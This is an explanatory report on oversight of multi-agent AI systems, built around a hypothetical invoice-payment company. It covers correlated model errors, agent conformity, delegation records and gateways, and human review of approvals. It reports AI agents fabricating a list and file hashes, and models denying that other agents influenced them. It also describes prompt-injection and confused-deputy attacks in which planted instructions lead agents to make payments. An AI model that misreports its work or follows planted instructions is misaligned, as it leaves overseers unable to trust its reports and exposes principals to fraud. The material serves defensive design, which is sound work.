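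The agents kept searching for the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. By then, each agent had recorded the list in its own memory. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that didn't exist.

Checks on individual agents would have had trouble with this case because, once o3 had made up the list, creating a file and searching for lost data were reasonable responses to what the other agents had been told. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents took the empty file as proof that the list was real, so the agent that made the file had unintentionally provided evidence for o3's mistake.

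Reid and colleagues propose, among other controls, recording where the contents of shared files came from (their provenance) and monitoring changes in a form that people can read. At the invoice company, a supplier record might carry the note "bank account added by the matching agent at 10:42 from invoice 4471". Software could then reject that record as confirmation of invoice 4471. The company also has to correct the false claim everywhere it is stored, so it needs to know which agents keep memories and be able to edit those memories.

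### Why agreement can mislead

If several agents look at an invoice and all name the same supplier, their agreement is a natural reason to be more confident in the answer. It is a weaker reason if they could easily have made the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

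Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model is less likely to disagree with the mistakes that remain.

The newer *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%.

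For the invoice company, suppose two agents each match 900 of 1,000 difficult invoices correctly, and compare two cases:

- With independent errors, both agents are wrong on 10 invoices. If they name the same wrong supplier a third of the time, they agree on 813 matches, of which about 3 are wrong (0.4%).
- With shared causes, both might be wrong on 50 invoices. If they name the same wrong supplier 60% of the time, they agree on 880 matches, of which 30 are wrong (3.4%).

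Agreement is about eight times less reliable in the second case, and no one could tell this from the agents' output. Disagreement is still very informative, because the agents name different suppliers on 120 invoices and at least one agent is wrong on each. The officer should look at the disagreements first, but should not treat the agreements as checked.

### When agents follow one another

Those models answered separately. Agents that can see each other's answers can also end up wrong together because some give up a right answer when the others disagree.

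*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people sometimes went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. A model answered multiple-choice reasoning questions alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same answer. In some versions, the six already had a track record from earlier questions. The table shows how many of the model's initially correct answers became wrong.

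| Model | Others wrong, no history | Others wrong after being right | Others right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 40% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama3-70B | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2-72B | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10% | 15% | 43% |

In the last column, the other agents gave the right answer, but the models had apparently learned to distrust the group and so moved away from an answer they would have chosen alone. A record of past accuracy can therefore distort a judgement in either direction.

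The measure counts every right answer that became wrong, so some of those changes may have other causes. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents do not reliably report whether other agents influenced them. When Weng and colleagues asked Qwen2-72B about 260 answers it had changed to match the group's, it denied any influence in 253 cases. Llama3-70B acknowledged influence for 160 of 254 such answers.

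Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, studied what makes a model conform to other participants' answers. They used smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and for factual questions they kept only those the model had first answered correctly. Conformity rose with the number of participants who gave the same wrong answer. Adding participants made little difference when their answers were a random mixture, so the effect depended on unanimity rather than group size alone.

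Models also gave in more often when their initial confidence was low or when they found the subject harder. A second agent therefore provides the least independent check on the invoices that most need one.

Confident phrasing in the other answers also increased conformity in every model. Hesitant phrasing reduced it in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2, so adding "I'm not sure" to a handoff is an unreliable way to pass on doubt.

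Talking can also help, since one agent may notice another's mistake. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes these two opposing effects of interaction. It says the spread of an unsupported claim is influenced by how the agents communicate, which ones are central, how much they trust each other and how many rounds they talk for. The orchestrator is the most central agent in the invoice network, so a false claim from it would reach every other agent in one step.

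### What an invoice handoff should carry

Since doubt disappears so easily from ordinary sentences, the handoff needs a separate place for it. The matching agent might pass invoice 4471 to the payment agent like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Pay the invoices, but hold anything from the firm we are in dispute with." |
| Result | Pay Northgate Paper $1,900, to the account ending 3382 |
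| Evidence | Amount: invoice PDF, page 1. Account: invoice PDF, page 2. Supplier: company database, record 218. |
| Assumptions | "Northgate" on the letterhead means Northgate Paper, not Northgate Print |
| Not verified | Whether the account belongs to the supplier. The database has an account ending 9015. |
| Confidence | Amount read correctly: 99%. Account number read correctly: 99%. Supplier identified correctly: 96%. |

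The first row copies the officer's words exactly, so an omission by the orchestrator doesn't become permanent. The evidence row points to the documents instead of describing them, which lets software or a person open the page and look. (The handoff should also carry the agent's permissions, which need controls of their own.)

The "Not verified" row is the most useful and probably the easiest to leave out. Software should reject a handoff that leaves it blank, and require the agent to write "none" if it has verified everything. The software can also act on what the row contains without a confidence score. In this example, the unverified account is enough reason to refer the payment to the officer.

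The 99% in the last row is the matching agent's confidence that the invoice shows an account ending 3382, which would be just as true if the invoice were forged. The payment agent therefore shouldn't use it as the chance that the payment is right. Suppose that, in the company's records, 80% of invoices with a new account number turned out to be genuine. The chance that the account is both correctly read and genuine is then 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%. This is far below the 0.975 threshold, which the payment would wrongly pass if the agent copied the 99%.

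The receiver may also have evidence the sender lacked, such as a call from the supplier that morning. And the two agents may differ in calibration, so one agent's 99% is only as reliable as the other's 90%. Recalibrating each agent separately would correct for this difference.

A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the reading agent reports odds of 99 to 1 and the matching agent agrees after looking only at the extracted text, the payment agent might treat these as two independent reports and multiply the odds, getting almost 10,000 to 1. Nobody has looked at the invoice again, so the odds should still be 99 to 1. The evidence row helps here too, because it shows that both reports are based on the same page.

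An agent can fill in a form with false information. The agent that reported fingerprints for missing files could easily have filled in an evidence field too, so software should confirm that each document exists and contains the stated value. Cemri and colleagues also found that standard message formats alone are often insufficient. Barrak adds that strict handoffs sometimes limited what later agents could do, which may explain the small accuracy losses in a few chains.

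### Getting a second opinion that adds something

The simplest protection against conformity is to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others'. At the invoice company, a second agent would read the PDF without seeing the first agent's result, and ordinary software would compare the two results. If the results differ, a third check or the officer decides. The agents shouldn't settle the disagreement by discussion, because debate can suppress a correct minority view, an effect documented in work that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites.

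Having two agents read a document separately removes the pressure that Weng and Zhu measured, but not the shared mistakes that Kim measured, since both agents can misread the same smudge. It also doubles the cost of reading, so it makes sense for large payments and poor scans but not for a $40 invoice from a regular supplier.

Where agents must see one another's answers, changing the prompt gives mixed results. Weng and colleagues found that when a previously reliable group was wrong, asking models to double-check their answers cut Llama3-70B's rate of abandoned answers from 44% to 23% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 31% to 45%. A prompt that described the model as an independent thinker helped both, though less than double-checking helped Llama3-70B.

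Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding a devil's advocate, a participant who gave a different wrong answer. Replacing the repeated answers with one short summary of what the others had chosen also helped. Hiding the other answers is simpler than adding a devil's advocate, which suits a payment system poorly because it deliberately introduces wrong answers. A devil's advocate also may not work with every model. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, a single dissenter made Qwen2-72B conform more.

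Using different models is a popular remedy, but it is weaker than it sounds. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, coming from the same company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers in the first set of questions and 6.6 in the second. Sharing an architecture was associated with another 7.6 points in the second set. If the average pair agrees on 60% of its joint mistakes, buying the second model from another company barely reduces that agreement. It may still protect against a fault peculiar to one company's models, and the buyer can test candidates on its own past invoices to find a pair whose mistakes overlap less.

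Giving the second agent different evidence is likely to help more than using a different model. The agent could ignore the invoice and work from the purchase order, the delivery note and previous payments. A forged invoice would deceive any number of agents that read only the invoice, but to deceive this one, the forger would also have to alter the company's own records. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes from its voting results that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus.

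### Checking the result against the original request

Each agent checks its work against the instruction it received, which may already be wrong. A person or system therefore has to compare the final result with the principal's original request. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the high-level objective, task success improved by 15.6%.

For the invoice company, this check would compare the payment file with the officer's original sentence before the file goes to the bank. The file could fail even if every payment matches its invoice, because one payment might go to the firm in dispute. If that firm's name is on a list, ordinary software can do the comparison with no risk of sharing a language model's mistakes.

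Checking a payment against a request such as "pay anything that looks routine" takes judgement. A language model can do this, but Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was larger when both models came from the same developer. A company that uses a model for the final check should first test it on past payment files with known errors and count how many errors it finds.

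The matching agent may already have overwritten an account number in the database, so the final check should use a copy of the supplier records made before the day's work began and list every account that has changed since.

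## Building limits and escalation routes into each delegation

The matching agent could overwrite an account number only because it had permission to write to the supplier database. Such permissions usually belong to the agent and stay the same across tasks. A company can instead set limits for each delegation, so that an agent has only the permissions required for its current task and loses them when the task ends.

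### The delegation record

Suppose the finance officer delegates the day's invoices to the orchestrator. Later that morning, the orchestrator gives the payment agent 400 invoices that the matching agent has finished. Each delegation has its own record:

| Field | Officer to orchestrator | Orchestrator to payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Finance officer | Finance officer, through the orchestrator |
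| Purpose | Pay today's invoices, but hold anything from the firm in dispute | Pay these 400 invoices, with the same hold |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, look up suppliers, propose supplier changes, assign payments | Make payments |
| Spending limit | $900,000 | $340,000 |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | 1 p.m. today |
| Further delegation | One more step | None |
| Needs approval | Any change of bank details; any payment above $5,000 to a new supplier | The same, plus any payment that differs from its invoice |
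| Person to ask | Finance officer, then the deputy | Finance officer, then the deputy |

Both records name the officer as principal. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes this a security requirement: at every step, a service should be able to trace an agent's authority back to a grant from a person.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for narrowing authority. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the actions it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it must not make (*X*). At each delegation, software combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

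(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The receiving agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both its role and the orchestrator's record allow, and it must follow every prohibition in either. For example, a matching agent's role might allow it to email suppliers, but it can't email them if the orchestrator's record doesn't include email.

*AgentCap* (2026), another design for agent permissions, treats a request for wider authority as malformed. The company should also log such requests, because an orchestrator that requests more authority than it has may be following someone else's instructions.

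Checking each record only against the one above it can let sub-agents overspend together. The orchestrator could create three payment agents with limits of $900,000 each. None would have a higher limit than the orchestrator, but together they could spend $2.7 million. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that handle money, reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also debits every payment from that budget. After giving the payment agent $340,000, the orchestrator could assign at most $560,000 more.

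The orchestrator can assign payments but can't make them. An article published by O'Reilly recommends this arrangement for a bookkeeping agent that sends payment requests to a banking agent, since only the banking agent needs authority to move money. Muruaga's rule that an agent can only pass on actions in its own scope doesn't directly allow this. The company has to separate permission to do something from permission to let another agent do it. Tomašev and colleagues call the second kind a "meta-permission". This separation is worthwhile because the orchestrator reads messages from every other agent and has many chances to pick up a planted instruction.

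The officer may not know the invoices' total at nine o'clock. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. The officer could let the agents read and match the invoices, then set the spending limit once they report the total.

The purpose is the hardest field to enforce. Muruaga's design includes a sentence describing the objective, but also requires lists of permitted resources and actions, and of resources the agent must never touch. Unless someone turns "hold anything from the firm in dispute" into a supplier number on the forbidden list, the hold will depend on the model's judgement.

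### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the human resources database who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it shows them. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

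When a request passes through several agents, it can be harder to identify who made it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment tool accepts the request. The tool can verify which agent is calling, but not that the request came from a stranger's email.

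Reid and colleagues describe another version, in which an agent without the necessary permission creates a new agent that has it. A limit on further delegation would stop the payment agent from doing this. AgentCap also requires an explicit rule about which types of agent may delegate to which.

A delegation record would stop the inbox attack if the payment tool checked it, because a record for summarising invoices doesn't permit payments. It would not stop a forged invoice among the 400 that the payment agent is supposed to pay, because paying invoices is within that agent's authority. The company therefore still needs the approval gate for changed bank details.

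### Checking authority before every action

An instruction such as "always ask before paying" is only part of a model's input, and the model may ignore it. Muruaga's design therefore sends every tool call through a gateway outside the model. Before allowing an action, the gateway checks that:

1. the agent's identity matches its place in the delegation chain
2. the action is within scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination
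3. the request belongs to this task and uses the current rules
4. a person has approved the action, if its score for irreversibility, potential damage and data sensitivity is above a threshold
5. the software can write the action to a log
6. the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

If any check fails or any information is missing, the gateway refuses the action.

Muruaga tested this on public collections of attacks in which an agent reads planted instructions. In the AgentDojo tests, which simulate office, banking, travel and chat tools, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on how easily the model is fooled.

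| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm in one action | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway was good at stopping attacks that needed two steps, such as reading a confidential file and then sending it to an outsider. It was much worse at stopping a single harmful action of a permitted kind, such as an otherwise normal payment with a wrong account number, because it doesn't check whether the details of an action are sensible.

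The gateway also interfered with legitimate work. The agent completed 68.8% of the banking tasks without the gateway, 58.8% with the gateway and a simulated person who approved actions, and 50.0% when the gateway refused everything that needed approval.

The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft in the InjecAgent tests rose from zero to 39.9%.

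The invoice company could find the list hard to write. A rule forbidding "change bank details" followed by "pay a supplier" would apply to those types of action across a whole session, so one changed account would block every payment for the rest of the day. Giving each invoice its own session would fix this, but the gateway doesn't track combinations across sessions. A fraudster could change the account while one invoice is being processed and collect the money on the next. A rule specific to each supplier, such as a waiting period after its bank details change, would suit the company better.

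Muruaga also proves that the damage a compromised agent can do never increases from one delegation to the next, provided that the software narrows every scope and keeps a running total of the budget used. The damage can stay the same, however, so the company still has to choose smaller limits. The direct evidence for longer chains is 99 scenarios with two to eight steps, all of which had the expected result. They are good evidence that the code follows its specification, but Muruaga designed them himself and none involved a company's live system.

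### Tracing authority to a person

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) represents delegations as links in a graph. Before an agent uses a document, for example, the software looks for a path of valid delegations to the agent from a person who is allowed to use that document. The agent also needs an active session in the right part of the organisation. If a delegation expires, its link no longer counts, and the check fails unless there is another valid path.

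They define six types of delegation: unrestricted, limited to certain actions or resources, conditional, limited in depth, limited in time, and valid only with approval from several principals. The types can be combined, so the payment agent's delegation could be limited in actions, time and depth.

In one example, Alice delegates work to a planning agent, which gives a document-reading agent permission to read a design file. The file contains a planted instruction to push code to production. The reading agent has no authority over the code, but the planning agent can delegate code changes to a coding agent. If the reading agent repeated the instruction persuasively enough in its summary, the planning agent might delegate the push to the coding agent, and the resulting chain of delegations would be valid.

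Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system allows an agent's action, some person with the necessary permission has delegated authority to that agent. As stated, the proof doesn't establish that this person made the current request. Suppose the finance officer and a trainee both use the same payment agent, and only the officer may pay suppliers. If the system checks only whether the agent may pay, it could find the officer's delegation and allow a payment the trainee requested. To avoid creating another confused deputy, the company should include the requester in the check or give each person a separate agent.

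Their experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack. In one experiment, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds on a graph with roughly 786,000 links. In Muruaga's, 99% of checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond, excluding network delays. Neither delay would be noticeable in a company that handles one invoice every 29 seconds.

Approval from several principals is useful for the few actions where one person's mistake or stolen password would be too damaging, such as raising the day's spending limit. The company could require approval from both the officer and the deputy, but then the absence of either would stop the work. If each is independently available 90% of the time, both are available 81% of the time. With a third person who is available as often, at least two of the three are available 97% of the time, so the company could accept approval from any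 two. Ibrahim and Li's core system doesn't count approvals, so other trusted software has to confirm that enough people have agreed before it adds the delegation. Two agents should not count as two principals, since both may be acting for the same person.

### What OAuth leaves open

OAuth is a standard that lets one application use an account in another. When the user clicks "Allow", the first application receives a token, a digital pass that lists what the application may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also uses OAuth.

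The standard suits one user and one application. According to O'Reilly, each later agent in a chain tends either to reuse the original token, which gives it too much authority, or to have no token, which leaves no record of its authority. The writer is developing an alternative, the Agent Identity Protocol, and so has an interest in highlighting this gap, but several other designers describe it too.

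*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists three OAuth extensions that help. Resource indicators restrict a token to a particular service, Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details of what the user allowed, and token exchange lets an agent obtain a new token for acting on someone's behalf.

A token issued through token exchange can contain nested "act" claims, which Muruaga points out list the agents that have acted so far. *AIP* (2026), which describes an Agent Identity Protocol, says the new token contains no record of the original chain. Muruaga's account is more precise, because the token exchange standard provides for such a list. But the list doesn't reduce what each agent may do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a client can request and receive a token with wider permissions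 than an earlier agent in the chain had.

The payment agent's token could therefore correctly list the officer and the orchestrator yet allow payments to any supplier. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain verify the authority back to the original person. For now, the invoice company would have to add its own gateway, which is fairly easy because it controls all the agents.

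Even then, the record can't list everything in advance. The bank might give the payment agent a virtual card that didn't exist when the officer approved the task. *Runtime Authorization* treats the use of that card as a new question of authority. The simplest rule is that an agent can't use anything it acquires until someone adds it to the record.

### Whom a sub-agent should ask

When the payment agent reaches a limit, it could send a request to the orchestrator, which could forward it to the officer if necessary. The payment agent could instead send the request straight to the officer.

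Asking the delegating agent first saves human time. Suppose the sub-agents raise 100 questions a day, and the orchestrator can answer 70 of them from the officer's instructions. If the officer had to answer those 70, it would take almost six hours and cost $350. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system that follows this approach, resolving failures at the lowest suitable level and sending a person only the conflicts that the agents can't settle.

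In that system, the managing layer receives only the approved result, not the failed attempts before it. This keeps the manager's work short, but a person who reads the manager's account won't learn, for example, that two attempts failed before the third succeeded.

In AESP, by contrast, every request for review goes to the human principal, and a parent agent can't approve it. The software attaches the list of agents between the sub-agent and the principal, so the principal can see where the request came from.

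Questions of fact should go to the delegating agent first, and requests for permission should go directly to a person. The orchestrator can reasonably answer "Which purchase order belongs to this invoice?" because the answer is already in the company's records. It can't authorise a payment above the payment agent's limits, because a planted instruction may have caused the request and may also have influenced the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues similarly let the system reassign reversible work automatically when a sub-agent fails, but require immediate termination or human escalation when the work is irreversible and critical.

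### Keeping requests intact

An approval request that passes through other agents can disappear or change on the way. Suppose two agents sit between the payment agent and the officer, and each loses or seriously alters 2% of requests. About 1.6 of the day's 40 requests would then fail to reach the officer intact.

Changing an escalation request can be worse than losing it. The payment agent might write, "Northgate Paper's invoice has a new bank account that nobody has verified." If the orchestrator shortened this to "Approve $1,900 to Northgate Paper, a regular supplier", the officer would probably approve the payment. This can happen without a malicious agent, because orchestrators routinely summarise messages. *Rethinking Access Control* lists preserving approval limits through summaries and delegation as an open problem.

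The gateway should therefore write the request itself, using the details of the blocked action, and send it to the officer. It can send a copy to the orchestrator, which may add a comment in a separate field but can't edit the original. If the request doesn't reach the officer, the gateway keeps blocking the action, so the payment is delayed rather than made without authorisation.

Existing tools don't automatically provide such a route. Zhu and Cai describe elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool request information from a user partway through a task. The user can accept, reject or cancel the request, but the client software controls how it is presented. If that client belongs to another agent, the company needs to check that the officer sees the tool's original request.

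*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that escalation is ineffective if the person contacted lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. The "person to ask" should therefore be someone who can resolve the question, who may be the purchasing manager for a disputed delivery and the finance officer for a new bank account.

### When nobody answers

An unanswered request should leave the payment on hold, as it does for a single agent. In a chain, the other agents also need notice of the hold. Suppose the payment agent asks for approval, but the orchestrator allows only twenty minutes for each payment task. The orchestrator may then treat the payment agent as failed and start another one, which asks for approval of the same payment. If the officer and the deputy each approve one request, the supplier could receive the money twice.

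The gateway can prevent this by notifying the orchestrator that the task is waiting for a person, and by allowing only one open request for each invoice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that returns an estimated waiting time and a reference number for the request. The agent can then do other work, such as processing the other 399 invoices, while it waits for the software to notify it of the decision.

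Suppose the gateway sends an unanswered request to the deputy at half past eleven. If neither the officer nor the deputy has replied by one o'clock, the payment agent's authority expires. If the officer approves the request at two, that approval should not restore the agent's authority. The orchestrator's authority lasts until five, so it can issue a new delegation for that invoice, and the gateway can check whether the officer's approval still applies. If the payment has not been made by five, it must wait until the officer delegates the work again.

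The gateway should repeat its checks after a delayed approval, because another agent may have paid the invoice by then, or the firm may have been added to the dispute list.

### Tying an approval to one action

If the officer's approval is just the word "yes" in a conversation, an agent could apply it to the wrong payment. Muruaga's gateway instead creates a single-use approval and attaches a hash, a short code computed from the action's type, target and details. The hash changes if any of these inputs changes.

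Suppose the officer approves a $1,900 payment to Northgate Paper's old account for invoice 4471. If the payment agent later submits the payment with the new account number, the hash won't match and the gateway will reject it. The gateway will also reject a payment if the approval has already been used, has expired or came from another session. All of these attempts failed in Muruaga's tests.

Agent-First Tool API stores the complete action while the officer decides, then runs the stored copy after approval. The agent therefore doesn't have to write out the payment again and risk a new mistake. If the officer says no, the agent receives the reason and can explain it to the person who requested the work.

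Neither method helps if the officer sees something different from what the software records as approved. The message on the screen must come from the same data as the hash or stored action, and that data must include everything that matters. If the hash covered the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, an agent could redirect the money after the officer had approved the payment.

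Requiring a new approval for every tool call would be excessive. A single payment might involve creating it, submitting it and saving the receipt. *Rethinking Access Control* argues that several calls can implement one decision, and that further calls within that decision's scope need no new approval. The officer could approve all three steps together, as long as the invoice, account and amount stay fixed.

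### Giving agents a reason to question a request

A request can meet every rule in its delegation record and still be a bad idea. For example, a fraudster might send six $5,000 invoices instead of one for $30,000 to stay under a payment limit. An agent may pay them because they fall within the "zone of indifference" that Tomašev and colleagues warn about, the range of requests an agent carries out without scrutiny.

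The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context to justify challenging the delegating agent or asking a person to verify it. For example, the payment agent might ask why one supplier has sent six nearly identical invoices on the same day.

There are good reasons to doubt that agents will do this reliably. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a sub-agent may be reluctant to reject a request because models tend to agree with others and follow instructions. They don't test whether friction works. The company could build some of this friction into software. For example, the gateway could pause when payments to one supplier reach 90% of a limit. The agent would still have to notice less predictable problems.

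If the payment agent challenged 5% of the 1,000 daily payments, the officer would spend more than four hours on 50 questions, at a cost of $250. The questions would have to prevent more than one average wrong payment a day to cover that cost. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that a system should add friction for human reviewers when uncertainty is high and let routine work continue.

### What signed reports can prove

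An agent can also ask another agent for evidence that it did the work properly. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, agent B might send agent A a signed report on agent C that includes the task completed, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing resources used. When B delivers its finished work, it also passes on signed statements from the agents below it.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds B's signing key signed the report and that nobody has changed it since. B may still not have examined C's work, and the score may be wrong.

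Suppose the search agent looks up 1,000 suppliers and gets 20 wrong. If the matching agent checks the results and catches 60% of the errors, it returns those 12 and signs the other 988, of which 8 are wrong. If it doesn't check anything, it signs all 1,000, including the 20 errors, and its report could look exactly the same as if it had checked.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A can also test B by secretly including work A knows is wrong. If the matching agent really catches 60% of errors, and each check is independent, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving ten false supplier records in a row, so ten approvals would be strong evidence that it wasn't checking.

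This is practical inside the invoice company, which can create false records and inspect the search agent's log. If B and C belong to another organisation, that organisation may refuse to allow either. Even a certificate could be out of date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator could build a good reputation under a valid identity and then secretly replace the model, and the signature would still be valid. The paper proposes monitoring an agent's behaviour for signs of such a change, though a gradual decline in the quality of its checks might be hard to distinguish from the effect of harder tasks.

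Cryptography can sometimes provide stronger evidence than a report. Tomašev and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the data. A supplier's agent could use one to prove that it had added up a confidential price list correctly, but not that the prices were honest.

The organisations also need to agree on who pays if a report is false. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted the authority. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, A would hold B liable under the contract between them, and B would seek compensation from C. They also suggest that an agent post a bond before it starts, which it could forfeit if it loses a dispute.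 Either measure would help A recover a loss, but only after it had happened.

Signed reports are therefore enough for work that A can check for itself or easily undo, but not for an irreversible payment that depends on a sub-agent nobody at the company can inspect. If a supplier's agent sends a signed report that the supplier's bank account has changed, the invoice company should treat it as a request, keep its own approval gate and phone the supplier on the number it already has.

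## Making review catch errors

An approval gate for changed bank details protects the invoice company only if the officer notices what is wrong with a request. The earlier formulas took the reviewer's catch rate as given. Some of the most direct evidence on that rate comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### How programmers supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, though users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

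Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.) Anthropic thinks newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, they still let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The figures can't show how many of those turns contained a mistake.

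Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

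The company also sampled almost a million actions by its customers' agents. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

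### Manual review compared with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that allows, blocks or escalates another agent's proposed action. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares it with people clicking through approval requests.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.) Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

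| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point to auto mode's catch rate.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

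In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than error, but they show that the same people can disagree with an agent when the question is worth thinking about.

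Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in an article announcing that most subscribers would now get it by default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a professional guarding a system they know well might catch far more than 13.6%. The test also used obviously dangerous commands, the kind auto mode is meant to block, and the published comparison omits how often either side would have stopped a safe command.

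A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

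### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can miss an error because they trust the agent too much, because they are tired, or because the screen doesn't show what they need. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a company that treats all three as carelessness will probably fix none of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far experts go along with an agent. They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for, and the analysts didn't know this.

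The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether the agent influenced them.

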